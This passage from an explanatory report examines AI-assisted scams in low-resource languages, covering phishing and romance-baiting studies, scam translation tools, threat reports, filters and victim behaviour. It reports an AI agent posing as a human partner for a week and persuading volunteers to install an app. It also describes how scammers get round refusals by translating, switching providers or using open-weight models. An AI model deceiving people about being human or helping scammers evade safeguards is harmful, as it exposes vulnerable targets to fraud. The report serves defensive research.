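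The models probably needed so few examples because Japanese isn't a low-resource language. They had already learned Japanese in pre-training, so the 20 emails only had to teach them a style. Twenty emails in isiXhosa couldn't teach the language to a model that hadn't already learned it.

### Romance scams in English

A phishing email has to be convincing once, whereas a romance scam can involve weeks of conversation. In one version, called romance baiting, scammers befriend or court someone online and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment.

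*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, tested whether a chatbot could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages in English with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

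The AI agent got 46% of the volunteers to comply, compared with 18% for the human partners, or roughly 10 people versus 4. Volunteers also gave the agent higher trust scores (p = 0.007), and most sent it more messages. One described it as "a very good listener". Some sometimes suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion.

The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few volunteers, and another ten dropped out before the end. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and professional scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, so people's preference for one app may explain some of the gap. Still, a model released in early 2025 was able to keep up a false identity in English for a week.

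The early stages of romance-baiting scams look like ordinary friendly conversation, so classifiers have little to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 artificial scam conversations of each type and ran them through three safety filters. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons. Even a classifier that worked perfectly in isiZulu would probably have the same difficulty with romance-baiting.

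The team also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the early work of finding targets and building trust, mostly through scripted text messages.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked their interviewees about AI. All 34 people interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day to polish their writing, draft replies and translate into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. The researchers describe these translations as having "native-level proficiency", but they didn't have native speakers rate them. Most of these languages have plenty of text online, so the interviews provide little evidence of how well ChatGPT translates scam messages into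 languages with less.

Full automation was still rare. Insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than paying for automated access to a model.

### Tools that cover more than 100 languages

Scammers can also buy software with built-in AI translation. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by the US non-profit C4ADS with the Associated Press, examined tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used.

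One of them, KT Smart Translation, lets a user log into accounts on 14 social media and messaging platforms and chat through a built-in translator. It connects to Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. The software also stores the conversations and can translate them into Chinese, so Chinese-speaking bosses can check what workers write.

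Its menus come in over a dozen languages, most of them from Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Horn of Africa. These are probably the workers' languages, since targets never see the menus. C4ADS notes that scam bosses can now recruit people regardless of language.

The list of 100 languages shows which languages a scammer can attempt, but not how good the results are. The developers of another tool, SCRM Champion, seem to have worried about quality. A 2024 job advertisement specified a function to translate messages back into the original language and an option to have "customer service" check a message before it went out. Back-translation would catch a message with the wrong meaning but, for the reason given earlier, would miss an awkward tone. A human checker who spoke the language well could catch both.

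These tools also make it easy to change models. CloudSeven, a program from the company behind SCRM Champion for monitoring scam workers, can connect to more than 20 AI models and providers. If a chatbot refuses a request or its developer closes an account, a user of such software can switch to another model or provider. SCRM Champion's maker shut down in December 2025, but C4ADS describes a wider market of similar suppliers.

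### Languages in OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI's reports on scams and influence campaigns that it has removed from ChatGPT are the best public record of which languages these operations use. The table lists cases for which OpenAI names the languages.

| Operation | Likely origin | Languages | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong Number", job scam | Cambodia | English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Haitian Creole | Some targets paid |
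| "Date Bait", romance scam | Cambodia | Indonesian | Scammers' messages suggest hundreds of targets and thousands of dollars a day |
| STORM-2035, propaganda | Iran | English, Spanish | Posts typically had 150–350 views and no likes |
| "No Bell", propaganda about Africa | Russia | Mainly English | African news sites published some articles |
| "Fish Food", propaganda | Russia | Russian, English, Spanish | Posts from one batch had between 57 and over 150,000 views |
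| International Burke Institute, propaganda | Russia | English, some German | Few views for typical posts |

The "Wrong Number" scam is the only case here that involves clearly low-resource languages. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the scammers offered high pay for trivial tasks, such as more than $5 for liking a single TikTok video, and then demanded deposits or fees. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, typically turning a target's message into Chinese, writing a reply in Chinese and having the model translate it into the target's language.

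The scammers had incoming messages to translate, so people were answering, and the translations must have been good enough to keep a conversation going. OpenAI also found evidence that some targets had paid, including conversations in which they demanded refunds, but it doesn't say which languages those people spoke. The scammers did try Kinyarwanda, but the victims might all have been English or Spanish speakers, so the case doesn't show that the scam worked in Kinyarwanda.

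"Date Bait" was probably more profitable, though OpenAI couldn't verify the scammers' figures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the network advertised a fake dating service to men in Indonesia, then used a chatbot and human workers to talk to them. Indonesian has far more text online than Swahili or Kinyarwanda. The network also employed Indonesian speakers, who could have corrected the model's mistakes, so its success doesn't show how well ChatGPT would have done alone.

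Other reports confirm that scammers commonly use models for translation but add little about small languages. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes this use in networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes it in another Cambodian group but doesn't name the languages.

These reports can't show how common each language is in AI-enabled scams. OpenAI sees only the activity on its own services and publishes only some of the cases it finds. Its investigators needed AI translation to follow "Wrong Number", so they may be more likely to miss scams in languages that they and their tools handle badly.

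### Propaganda and political persuasion

The propaganda cases in the table were mostly in English, Spanish and Russian, even when the subject was Africa. The person behind "No Bell" wrote most prompts in English and produced articles that praised Russia and criticised the United States, Britain and Ukraine. Some of the text appeared on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in countries including Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. News sites published some of the longer articles under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. Many people in these countries read English, so a propagandist can reach them without using Kiswahili or isiZulu.

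Even a well-written post in Hausa would need an audience. In "Fish Food", views seem to have depended more on who posted than on the quality of the writing. A single prompt produced seven posts for X. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews with people who make or study political content, found that AI was already helping small teams work in new places but was still limited in many of India's languages. One Indian political consultant also hired local staff. Ethan Tu, founder of Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of some accounts because they wrote so well in several languages. He thought real Taiwanese people couldn't have translated so quickly and well.

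A model's ability to persuade is separate from its command of the language. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested persuasion in a randomised experiment in August 2025, probably in English. Some participants chatted with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, which argued in favour of immigration. Others watched a person make the case in a 30- to 60-second video. The chatbots changed opinions more than the video did, though the format may explain part of the difference, since a conversation takes longer and can address a person's doubts. The chatbots argued the assigned side in every conversation without a jailbreak.

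### What follows for low-resource languages

None of these experiments tested a low-resource language, and the question seems to get little attention in the wider literature. *SoK*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reviewed 56 core studies of AI-written phishing, and its overview listed each study's focus and type of message but not its language.

The English and German results therefore can't be used to estimate the click rate for isiZulu or Hausa, but they suggest that bad writing alone may not protect people. Czybik and colleagues spent $0.03 to generate each email and had a 10.4% click rate, or about $0.29 per click. If clumsy isiZulu cut the click rate to 1%, each click would still cost only $3. These figures exclude the cost of sending messages and turning clicks into money, which could determine whether the scam is profitable. But a scammer who can make hundreds of dollars from one victim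 has little reason to give up just because most readers notice the mistakes.

The results for short, formal messages probably carry over to other languages better than those of the romance experiment. A fake bank notice needs only a few correct sentences, and a scammer can copy much of it from a real one. A week of affectionate chat gives a model hundreds of chances to make a mistake, and in Indian languages, native speakers found models weakest at casual writing. An AI agent got 46% of people to install an app in English, but that doesn't show it could do the same in Kannada.

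A scam network can also make up for a model's weaknesses by hiring people who speak the language, as "Date Bait" did. A speaker who corrects a model's drafts can handle more messages than one who writes each from scratch. A model that writes passable Hausa may be almost as useful to such a network as one that writes it perfectly.

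## Whether filters and people stop messages in a local language

Once a scammer has sent a message, only the recipient's filter or the recipient can stop it. Built-in scam warnings on phones mostly cover widely used languages, though filters also check links and senders, which don't depend on language. Researchers often say filters work less well in low-resource languages, but nobody seems to have measured this in a filter in everyday use. The evidence about recipients is better. In one experiment, government employees in Melanesia clicked on a request for help more than twice as often when it was in their local language rather than English.

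### How a filter scores a message

A filter on the recipient's side can use a message's wording, links and sender. Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, uses all three. According to Google, software on the phone compares the text with known spam patterns. If the text contains a link, the app also sends it to Google, which checks whether the site is malicious. Android Authority reported in 2024 that the app would also warn people about links from unknown senders and let them hide messages from foreign numbers not in their contacts.

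Only a filter's check on wording depends on language. It can check a link to a fake pension website the same way in an English or isiZulu message, because the address is the same.

Suppose a filter flags any message that scores 5 points or more. Real filters learn their weights from data, but the numbers here are invented. A text about a pension comes from an unknown foreign number (2 points), links to a week-old website (2 points) and uses wording typical of pension scams (3 points). In English it scores 7, so the filter flags it. If the filter can't recognise the wording in isiZulu, the same text scores 4 and gets through. But if the website is on a list of known scam sites, which is worth 5 points by itself, the filter stops the text in either language. A recipient filter, unlike an AI provider's guardrail classifier, may therefore catch a scam in a language it can't analyse.

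A filter's poor analysis of wording matters most when a message has no link and comes from a local number, which may be true of the first greeting in a romance scam.

A filter that accepts text in every language won't necessarily detect scams in all of them. In 2023, Google replaced the part of Gmail's spam filter that turns text into numbers. The new part, RETVec, works from the characters in each word, so it can process any language. Google (2023) reported that the change improved spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%, but gave no figures for individual languages. RETVec only converts the text, so the classifier that uses its output could still do badly in isiZulu if it was trained on few labelled examples in that language.

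*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on scam texts, found that high-quality public datasets are mostly in English, though researchers have also worked on detection in Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. Google and the phone networks have private data, so their filters aren't necessarily weaker in other languages.

### Language models as phishing detectors

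A filter built on a large language model might cover more languages, because the model has already learned them in pre-training. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. They machine-translated English emails into Bangla (Bengali), Chinese and Hindi. After removing unsuitable emails, they had 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails in each language. They gave the models only the text of each email.

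All three models caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in every language, and none caught fewer in another language than in English. But all three raised more false alarms in other languages than in English. The table gives the share of legitimate emails that each model flagged as phishing.

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
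| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4 emails in English and 52 in Bangla. Of the 61 Bangla emails it flagged, only 9 were phishing.

No model missed more phishing emails after translation, so the results don't support Hasan and colleagues' conclusion that the models are vulnerable to multilingual attacks. But with only nine phishing emails, the test was too small to rule this out. A detector that misses a quarter of phishing emails would still catch all nine about once in every 13 tests.

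However, the false alarms could indirectly weaken protection, because an email provider would have to reduce the sensitivity of a filter that hides 31% of legitimate Bangla emails.

It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the languages themselves. Grok-3 did as badly in Chinese, which has plenty of text online, as in Bangla. Translation may also have made genuine emails look suspicious, particularly because two of Hasan and colleagues' three prompts tell the model to look for grammatical errors. Their study included no African or Pacific language, and newer models may do better.

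### Which languages phone warnings cover

Google launched its Scam Detection warnings for texts in March 2025, in English, for users in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that by February 2026 the warnings had reached more than 20 countries and several other languages. The table compares them with three similar kinds of warning.

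| Warning | Coverage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in Google Messages | Over 20 countries; languages include English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish | February 2026 |
| Chat-app notifications on Google's Pixel phones | English only | March 2026 |
| Calls on Pixel phones | 12 countries, none of them in Africa | May 2026 |
| Samsung's own warnings for calls | South Korea | November 2026 |

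Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* describes the chat-app limit, and its *Use Scam Detection* lists the 12 countries. Users must turn on the call warnings themselves.

Even in a country on the list, the warnings may not work in the languages most people speak. When Google brought call warnings to India in November 2025, they supported only English, so they didn't help people who received scam calls in Hindi. BusinessGhana's *Google steps up AI scam protection in India but gaps remain* reported that the alert itself also appeared only in English. The warnings ran only on recent Pixel phones, and Pixels make up less than 1% of the Indian smartphone market, according to Storyboard18's *Google rolls out on-device scam detection in India* (2025).

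Coverage is even narrower for scams that manipulate people gradually, such as fake job offers and romance baiting. Google uses its Gemini model to detect these on some phones, but in February 2026 it offered this only in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Google piloted its warnings about dangerous links in India, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. A check that doesn't depend on a message's wording may be easier to introduce in countries with many languages.

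These lists change quickly. *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) reported in October that Google was extending its chat-app warnings to many more Android phones worldwide, and Google may have added languages since March. Samsung seems to be preparing warnings for calls on WhatsApp, Telegram and other apps, again starting in South Korea, based on code found in a test version (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls*), but it hasn't announced them.

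The retired teacher near Durban could benefit from a link check on her phone. But none of these sources lists isiZulu, or any other low-resource language, among the languages in which the phone analyses a message's wording.

### The claim that filters are weaker in small languages

To measure how many more scams get through in a low-resource language, researchers would have to send the same messages through the same filter in that language and in English. No published study seems to have done this with a commercial filter.

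*Language as Lure* (Spero, Seow and colleagues, 2025), a study of government employees in Melanesia, says in its abstract that low-resource languages "are likely to have less effective mail filters". Two of the researchers put it more firmly, without "likely", in the University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI 'help scams'*, where they write that filters are less effective for many Pacific languages because developers have little data. Giovanni Russello, who led the research, says the same about languages like Sāmoan in PMN News' *Church-linked phishing emails in Pacific languages have high success rates*. None of these statements includes a detection rate.

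In *Linguistic Hooks*, Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2026) tried to send simulated phishing emails in English to the Gmail accounts of African refugees in the United States whose main language was Kiswahili. Gmail's spam filter blocked many of the emails. The study didn't also send Kiswahili versions, which would have shown whether Gmail blocked fewer emails in that language.

Other researchers have built detectors for particular languages. In *Detecting Phishing Emails in Nigerian Pidgin English*, Alhassan (2026) trained one on 870 emails that native speakers had checked. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa* (2025) covers a language spoken in Malawi. An and colleagues, cited by Hasan and colleagues, found lower accuracy in low-resource languages. These projects test experimental software, so we can infer little from them about how Gmail or Google Messages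 performs.

The claim is still plausible, but the size of the gap is unknown and could be small for scams that rely on a known malicious link.

### A phishing test in Melanesia

Spero and colleagues worked with the IT department of a national government in Melanesia, a region of the south-west Pacific. Once a month for four months, 2,000 employees received a simulated phishing email in either English or the local language. All the employees were competent in both languages. The researchers recorded who opened each email and who clicked the link, which led to an explanation of the exercise and a survey.

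The country's name was withheld to protect privacy, so outsiders can't look up how much text its language has online. The language is probably low-resource by any definition, since the region's national languages have little online text.

| Email | Apparent sender | Message | More clicks in the local language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiiExpress | A delivery company | An order is on its way; click if it isn't yours | No effect reported |
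| Jet Pacific | An airline | Return trips from $89 | No effect reported |
| Budget | Someone called Sione | Please check the updated budget | Yes |
| Church | An individual | Please review the agenda before Sunday's meeting | Yes, more than double |

The church email in the local language had the highest click rate, at over 30% of recipients, according to the University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture*. The researchers' own article puts the figure at nearly a third. That was more than double the rate for the English version, which must therefore have been below about 17%.

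Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even if only 250 people had received each version, a gap of 15 percentage points would be about four times its standard error, the amount the gap would typically vary by chance.

The 30% click rate in Melanesia may not hold elsewhere. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found that dangerous interactions with phishing emails vary so much between organisations that results from one can't be reproduced across industries. The Melanesian rate therefore can't be fairly compared with the 10.4% for personalised emails at the German university. The comparison between languages is more reliable, because the same employer's staff received both versions. Most scams also require more than a click, and the experiment didn't measure how many people would have given away a password or money.

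The researchers created all eight versions and don't mention using AI to write them. The phrase "AI 'help scams'" in their article's title refers to the wider threat. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to good writing in their own language, but not whether a model could have produced it.

Language errors might have removed the advantage. One participant reported clicking because the email was "in correct [national language]" and so seemed to come from a relative or friend. But the church email was only one sentence, which leaves a model little room for mistakes.

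### Why the local language may have helped

Spero and colleagues suggest three reasons. People may trust a sender who writes in the local language because they assume the sender belongs to their own group. Melanesian societies also place great weight on helping others, and the researchers describe a local concept, roughly "one talk", that obliges people to help those who share their language or culture. Finally, psychologists have found that people tend to reason less emotionally in a foreign language (the foreign-language effect), so an appeal for help may have less emotional pull in English.

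A general willingness to help would explain why personal requests succeeded more often than company emails, but it would have that effect in both languages. It can explain the difference between languages only in combination with one of the other two causes. For example, people might feel obliged to help only those who seem to belong to their group.

A new experiment could test whether the cause is trust in the group or the foreign-language effect. If trust is the cause, an English email should do almost as well when it has other signs that the sender is an insider, such as the name of a village or a known relative. A local-language email from an obvious outsider should do worse. If emotion is the cause, the sender's identity should matter less, and a frightening message from a bank should also work better in the local language. The effect should then be weakest among people who grew up speaking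 both languages equally.

The company emails are a poor test of the emotional explanation, because cheap flights and a parcel notice aren't very emotional. They also differed from the personal requests in subject, sender and purpose. With two emails of each kind, the researchers can't tell which of these differences mattered.

A simpler explanation is that the language has to suit the message. If people in this country usually discuss church business in the local language, an English agenda would look odd. A local-language airline advertisement might also look odd if airlines there usually advertise in English. This would explain both the strong result for the church email and the lack of a reported effect for the company emails. Researchers could test this by first asking employees which language they expect for each kind of message.

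Some participants also said they trusted emails in their own language because they assumed scammers wouldn't use it. That assumption may have been reasonable when few outsiders could write the language. If scams in it become common, people may become more suspicious, and scammers could gain less from using it.

### How people respond to English as a second language

Menon and colleagues also studied readers, comparing 19 recently resettled African refugees, 142 African students at an American university, most of them from Kenya, and 184 US-born students who spoke only English. Every phishing email was in English and appeared to come from the university. Refugees received 12 emails over two weeks, while students received one a week for four weeks.

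| Group | Emails delivered | Opened | Clicked | Gave personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 228 | 32% | 1.8% | 0% |
| African students | 568 | 26% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| US-born students | 736 | 55% | 9.2% | 3.4% |

The refugees may look safest partly because they didn't understand the emails. They came from a group of 48, of whom 44% said they spoke no English and 65% said they couldn't read it well. They had also just attended workshops that covered online safety, and some people had trouble logging into the new email accounts. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that language is a confounding variable and that an attack in the refugees' own language could be more dangerous.

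They also describe the refugees' behaviour as cautious, partly because some replied to emails with questions. But a reply shows a scammer that the person is interested, which is what the scammer wants in a romance or job scam. During the workshops, where Kiswahili interpreters were present, many refugees handed the researchers their travel documents despite being told to keep such records confidential. It was reasonable to trust a university team working with a resettlement agency, but handing over the documents suggests that the refugees' caution about English emails didn't extend to people who had gained their trust.

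The African students' lower click rate came entirely from opening fewer emails. They clicked in 25% of the emails they opened, compared with 17% for the US-born students. The researchers found no overall effect of group on how often students gave away information, so the study doesn't show that either group was more careful.

A larger survey makes it easier to tell inattention from caution. For *Why They Ignore English Emails*, Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) surveyed 284 Germans, 276 South Koreans and 302 Japanese people, none of them native English speakers. In a role-playing task, participants were more likely to ignore English emails without inspecting them carefully than emails in their own language, especially if they lacked confidence in English. The German and South Korean participants generally followed the instructions in own-language emails, also without inspecting them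 carefully.

These people were therefore inattentive in both languages. This put them at risk in their own language but happened to protect them from phishing in English, though it would also make them miss genuine English messages. The survey measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, and German, Korean and Japanese all have plenty of text online. Still, the pattern could apply equally to speakers of isiZulu.

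A later version of the study, *Experiences, Behavioral Tendencies, and Concerns of Non-Native English Speakers* (Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2022), also lists three difficulties that participants reported with English phishing: understanding the content, noticing unnatural language and finding similar cases. They would have no trouble understanding a scam in their own language, and they would notice errors more easily. But if a model writes the language well enough to avoid errors, they lose that clue.

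People who are fluent in English as a second language may be better at spotting English phishing than native speakers. For the conference poster *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 fluent English speakers living in the United States, 100 each whose native language was Mandarin, Korean, Spanish or English. They judged simulated emails that were phishing, legitimate or ambiguous, and the second-language speakers were at lower risk than the native English speakers. The abstract gives no rates, so the size of the difference is unclear. People who have moved abroad and become fluent may also differ from native speakers in education or experience.

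### When a message in one's own language raises suspicion

The poster seems to conflict with the Melanesian experiment. Thomsen and colleagues found "weariness" (presumably wariness) of emails in people's native language as one theme, whereas some people in Melanesia clicked because an email was in their language.

The difference may come from which language people expect. A Korean speaker in the United States gets most official emails in English, so an unexpected one in Korean stands out. In South Korea, emails in Korean are normal, and Hasegawa and colleagues found that people there tended to follow the instructions in them. The church request in Melanesia probably seemed normal in the local language too. On this account, people are less suspicious of a message in their own language only when they would expect that language from the sender and for the subject. None of the four studies was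 designed to test this explanation, but it fits their results better than a general rule that people trust messages in their own language.

Limited English gives unreliable protection against scams. Someone in Mombasa who ignores English emails because they are hard to read hasn't learned to recognise a scam, and a chatbot's translation into Kiswahili removes the language barrier.

The kind of message also matters, since the Melanesian experiment found an advantage for the local language only in personal requests. A scammer might therefore gain little by writing a fake pension notice in isiZulu, particularly if the retired teacher usually hears from her pension fund in English. The scammer could gain much more by using isiZulu in a request that seems to come from someone at her church, and such a request needs only a sentence or two of good isiZulu.

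## Whether the weaknesses add up for speakers

A scam has to get past every layer of protection, so the effects of weaknesses in several layers multiply. People who speak a low-resource language could therefore face much more risk than any one gap suggests, but nobody seems to have measured all the layers for the same language. When people receive scams in their own language, weak filters and well-written messages probably do much more damage than AI models' weak refusals. Figures on scam losses suggest that a language barrier can protect people, but none of them separates the effect of language from the effects of wealth, payment systems and policing.

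### Multiplying the layers

In the target case, the expected number of victims is a product:

victims = attempts × chance of obtaining the text × chance of passing the filters × chance of deceiving the reader

An attempt here means that a scammer tries to get a model to write a message for one person. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Setting | Text obtained | Passes filters | Deceives reader | Victims per 1,000 attempts |
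|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| Other language | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 28.5 |
| Other language, refusals as in English | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 27.0 |
| Other language, filters as in English | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 7.1 |
| Other language, clumsy text | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 5.7 |

The scam has 6.3 times as many victims in the other language as in English, though none of the individual chances is more than four times as high. Better refusals would save 1.5 people per 1,000 attempts, while better filters would save about 21. Refusals make little difference here because the model writes the text 90% of the time even in English, where a request for a polite pension reminder also looks harmless.

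Refusals could matter a lot with different numbers. If models wrote such messages only 10% of the time in English, lowering the other language's rate to match would cut the number of victims from 28.5 to 3, as long as scammers had no other way to get the text.

Researchers estimate other risks from AI by multiplying factors in a similar way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the paper's nine scenarios, and none of the four factors was the main reason.

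*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to do this when the inputs are uncertain. Experts give a range for each factor, and a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, which produces a range of results. For scams, that range would be wide. If experts could say only that between 5% and 20% of messages pass the filters in the other language, the table's 28.5 victims would become a range of 7 to 28.5, even with every other number fixed.

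### Ways round a refusal

A scammer who wants a message in isiZulu can ask for it in isiZulu, ask in English and translate the answer, or use an open-weight model on his own computer. A refusal protects the victim only if every route fails. Suppose a direct request in isiZulu works 50% of the time and a request in English followed by translation works 90% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.1), or 95%. Blocking the isiZulu route completely would lower that only to 90%.

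Translation is also cheap. Yong and colleagues noted in 2023 that Google charged $0.02 per 1,000 characters, so translating a 300-character text message cost less than a cent. They also noticed that GPT-4's harmful answers in low-resource languages tended to be less detailed than its answers to an English jailbreak. A scammer may therefore get better material by starting in English and translating the result. Scam compounds already use tools with built-in translation.

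Scammers can also use open-weight models. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *The use of AI to target regional, culturally significant language groups* that people can train these models further on a regional language.

Refusals would matter more where a chatbot writes the language much better than the alternatives. They could also matter in long conversations, because a scammer who relies on one chatbot needs it to produce every reply. Even then, the safeguard may not need to work in the victim's language. The "Wrong Number" scammers wrote their replies in Chinese for ChatGPT to translate, so a classifier that worked only in Chinese could have caught a suspicious reply before anyone in Rwanda received it.

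So better refusals in isiZulu would probably do little on their own to protect isiZulu speakers targeted by scams. They matter much more for isiZulu speakers who use a chatbot themselves, because these users ask in their own language and aren't trying to get round the safeguards.

### Clumsy writing and small markets

In the table, clumsy text brings the number of victims down to 5.7, close to the English figure, even though the filters let through four times as much. A community can have weak filters and still be fairly safe, as long as scammers write its language badly. This protection disappears if the models improve or scammers hire people who speak the language.

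Another assumption in the table is that scammers make 1,000 attempts in each language. They would have to make about 158 attempts in the other language for every 1,000 in English to produce the same number of victims. If they made fewer than that and the two communities were the same size, speakers of the other language would be safer than English speakers despite weaker protection at every step.

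Before chatbots, most phishing was in English. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails that Gmail detected over five months. English accounted for 83% of the phishing emails. In Japan, however, 78% of attacks on users were in Japanese, and in Brazil 67% were in Portuguese. In India, where most people speak a language other than English at home, about 98% of attacks were in English.

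Living in a poor country didn't keep people safe from attack. After adjusting for factors such as age and email use, the odds of being targeted were more than twice as high in the Democratic Republic of Congo as in the United States.

These figures cover only the attacks that Gmail caught, and Simoiu and colleagues warn that its accuracy may vary by region. If Gmail missed more scams in isiZulu, the data would undercount the scams that isiZulu speakers received. The bias may be small for phishing, because Gmail identified those emails by their links.

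More recent reports also suggest that attempts in small languages are rare. Gibson (2026), in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu*, tells South African readers that their next scam message will almost certainly be in English. The NCSC says scams in te reo Māori and Pacific languages have made up a small minority of reported incidents in New Zealand, partly because paying human translators made them unprofitable. But few people in New Zealand speak these languages, so the risk to each speaker could still be high even if the share of reports is small.

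AI changes the economics of scams most in small languages. Suppose a scam earns an average of $1 per person it reaches, after messaging costs. If hiring and training speakers of a language costs $50,000, the scam must reach 50,000 people to break even. If software cuts that cost to $500, it needs to reach only 500. The saving hardly matters in English, where a scammer can reach millions of people anyway, but for a language with 100,000 speakers, it could make it profitable to target its speakers for the first time.

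Japan shows how heavily scammers can target one language in a rich market. According to The Sun (Malaysia) (2025), the security company Proofpoint analysed 240 million scam emails from May 2025 and found 81% were aimed at Japanese speakers. A Proofpoint employee said that people used to recognise such emails by their unnatural wording, and that AI now helps criminals write convincing ones. In many of the emails, the scammers posed as securities firms. A poor community with few online investors would be a much less attractive target, even if a model wrote its language perfectly.

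Lower losses don't necessarily mean less harm, though. Losing fifty dollars might be a minor annoyance to an investor in Tokyo but take a month's food from a family elsewhere. The product is a count of victims, so it doesn't measure how much each one is harmed.

### When one chance depends on another

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the chances are independent. Suppose half the messages in the other language are fluent and half are clumsy. Fluent messages pass the filters 30% of the time and deceive 27% of readers, while clumsy ones pass 10% of the time and deceive 3%. The averages are still 20% and 15%, as in the table, but 1,000 attempts now produce about 40 victims instead of 28.5, because the messages that get through are mostly the convincing ones.

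The opposite can also happen. A filter trained on correct spelling might catch a fluent scam but miss a garbled one. If 10% of fluent messages and 30% of garbled ones got through, there would be about 17 victims.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the chance at each step only among the messages that got through the previous one. The existing figures weren't measured this way. In the German phishing experiment, for example, the university let the emails past its spam filter, so the click rate includes messages that a filter might have stopped.

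The number of attempts also depends on the filters. If better filters made a language unprofitable, scammers might stop targeting its speakers, who would then gain more than the table shows. But scammers who can send messages almost for free might instead send four times as many.

### Why the risk could peak before it falls

The last rows of the table can also describe stages in one language's history. At first, the text is clumsy and the filters are weak, so 1,000 attempts produce 5.7 victims. Then the writing improves, and the number rises to 28.5. Once the filters catch up with those for English, the number falls to 7.1. The rise would be steeper if scammers sent more messages as their success improved. With 200 attempts at the first stage and 1,000 at the second, the number of victims would grow from about 1 to 28.5.

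A model's writing in a language could well improve before scam filters do, because the model can learn from ordinary text, such as news articles and Bible translations. A scam filter also needs examples of scams in that language, and few exist until scammers start using it. Readers need time to adapt too, and NCSC expects communities that have rarely seen scams in their own language to be easier to deceive.

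People can take longer than a few months to adapt to scams. In *Kelmid petsid Eesti elanikelt poole aastaga välja 13,2 miljonit eurot* (Tähismaa, 2026), an Estonian police official says that people may be more aware of scams but still fall for the same schemes as a year earlier.

The peak could be avoided, since filters can already check links and senders in any language, and a filter built on a large language model could improve as the model's writing does. The peak would be hardest to avoid for messages without a link, such as a request from someone claiming to attend the same church.

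### What happened in Estonia

Estonia is the closest thing to a real test of what happens when a language barrier falls. Estonian is a small language that narrowly misses the usual definition of low-resource. In *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, the country's Information System Authority (RIA) says that the barrier collapsed in 2025. People could once recognise many scams by their poor Estonian or their use of Russian, but scammers now used fluent Estonian. People lost three times as much to fraud that year as in 2024.

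RIA's *July in cyberspace* describes a wave of calls supposedly from the Estonian Health Insurance Fund. The callers had mostly spoken Russian only a few months earlier, but more and more of them now spoke fluent Estonian.

However, people made those calls, not AI. According to RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025*, foreign call centres had recruited Estonian speakers, and a single scam often involved two or three of them playing different officials. The agency expects calls from machines in the coming years. Criminals were already using AI to produce phishing emails, messages and websites.

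In a separate count, the Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* puts 2025 losses at nearly €31 million from 3,685 victims. Scam calls accounted for about €11.5 million, more than a third of the total. The Estonian figures show how much damage fluent scammers can do, but give little indication of how much of it chatbots caused.

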